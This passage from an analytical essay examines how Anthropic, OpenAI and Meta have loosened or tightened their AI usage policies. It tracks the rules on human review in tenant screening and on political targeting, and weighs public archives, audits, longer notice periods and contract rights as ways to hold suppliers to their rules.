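Anthropic described both changes as clarifications, although one appears to remove Lodgerank's duty and the other clearly imposes it. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports that several of the latest changes formalise rules Anthropic was already applying. The practical difference may therefore have been smaller than the wording suggests, though a vendor that had read only the 2025 announcement would hardly have known this.

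The 2026 wording is better for applicants in one important way, because somebody must now tell them about the AI. In 2024 Anthropic required businesses to tell their "customers or end users", so Lodgerank could have complied by telling landlords. But the 2024 policy banned scoring people on their trustworthiness outright, without today's wording about notice or consent. It also asked for a "qualified professional" to do the review, whereas a person with suitable training or experience is now enough unless the law requires a licence.

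Anthropic has loosened its rules on politics twice. In 2024 it banned all campaigning and lobbying, so a tenants' union could not have used Claude to write to a councillor about rent control. Users complained that the broad restrictions hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. In 2025 Anthropic allowed most of this but kept its bans on deception and on targeting voters. According to Business Today, it dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting in November 2026, which allows, for example, voter information in several languages. It still bans deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data.

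The change makes political consultants more likely to become Anthropic's customers, but it is not a clear case of commercial pressure. The old ban stopped much harmless work, and Anthropic timed the new rule to take effect nine days after the American midterm elections, when it had the least commercial value. Voters may still be worse off, because the old ban prevented Claude from helping campaigns use truthful messages to exploit each voter's particular fears.

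### OpenAI, Meta and the direction of change

OpenAI also loosened its rules when it deleted its ban on military use, and two years later it signed its agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI says the agreement protects its red lines because the company controls the safety measures, runs the models only in the cloud and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. These arrangements may restrain the Pentagon better than a ban in a public policy would. But the public could see that OpenAI had deleted the ban, and might never learn of an amendment to the contract.

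| Revision | Direction | Reason given or reported | Likely commercial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024: deletes its military ban | Looser | Easier partnerships with armed forces | Opens the defence market |
| Anthropic, June 2024: requires human review for high-risk uses | Stricter | Serious consequences for individuals | Raises vendors' costs |
| Anthropic, June 2024: allows products for minors, with safeguards | Looser | Benefits such as tutoring | Opens the education market |
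| Meta, July 2024: allows training on Llama's outputs | Looser | Possibly market share, according to Klyman | Attracts developers |
| Anthropic, September 2025: limits high-risk duties to consumer-facing uses | Looser | Growing business use | Lowers costs for vendors that sell to businesses |
| Anthropic, September 2025: allows most political writing | Looser | The ban hindered legitimate work | Attracts researchers and campaigners |
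| Anthropic, November 2026: applies high-risk duties to every such recommendation | Stricter | Clarification | Raises those vendors' costs again |
| Anthropic, November 2026: drops its blanket ban on voter targeting | Looser | Allows legitimate campaign work | Attracts political consultants |

Six of these eight changes loosened a rule, and each of the six probably made the supplier's product more attractive to some customers. The table leaves out several stricter rules, such as Anthropic's 2025 section on cyberattacks and its more detailed 2026 weapons rules. Those also fit the sceptics' prediction, because a supplier that bans malware loses few honest customers.

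The return of the human review requirement is the main exception. Anthropic may have restored it because the company was growing fast enough to withstand losing some vendors. A less flattering explanation is that the requirement drives away few vendors if nobody checks whether they follow it. Lodgerank's competitors, for example, will not leave Anthropic over a review they can safely skip. The wording of the policy cannot show which explanation is right.

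### What could hold a supplier to its rules

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document". It needs to be able to change the policy in response to new kinds of misuse, but that also lets it drop a rule when an important customer complains. There are at least four ways to make that harder.

The first is a public record of changes. Anthropic already keeps old versions of its policy on its website, with their effective dates. Outsiders keep copies too, and ConductAtlas, a commercial tracking service, has captured five versions. Without such archives, it would be hard to show that the disclosure duty in 2024 covered only customers and end users. But a record exposes a change only after the supplier has decided on it, and Anthropic announced publicly that it was narrowing its high-risk rule in 2025.

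A supplier could go further by giving longer notice when it weakens a rule than when it tightens one. Anthropic's policy doesn't make this distinction, and the company announced its last three revisions 27 to 35 days before they took effect. If it had to wait six months before removing a protection, tenants' groups would have time to object, and it could still ban a new type of cyberattack quickly.

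An outside audit could test whether the supplier enforces its rules, which a public record cannot do. An auditor could pick 50 tenant-screening vendors and ask Anthropic what it had done to check each one. Auditors could also read private contracts and report how many exempted a customer from human review, without naming the customers. Anthropic's policy assigns enforcement to its Safeguards Team and does not provide for an independent check. If Anthropic chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient, as accountants sometimes are with their clients.

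Anthropic could also give someone else a contractual right to enforce its promise to keep a rule. Its Bedrock terms currently give applicants no such right, although Microsoft's terms for Grok give one to an outsider. A supplier might be reluctant to let millions of applicants sue, but it could make a narrower promise to its vendors. For example, Anthropic could guarantee Lodgerank that no competing vendor would be exempted from the review. Lodgerank would then have a commercial reason to enforce a rule that protects applicants, because an exempt competitor could take its customers. The standard contracts Lodgerank signs contain no such promise.

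The last possibility is the supplier's corporate form. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. That duty makes it easier for them to defend giving up revenue to protect applicants, which matters more now that the company has public shareholders. But it does not oblige them to keep any particular rule, and Anthropic already had this corporate form when it narrowed the review requirement in 2025. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, so a rejected applicant could not.
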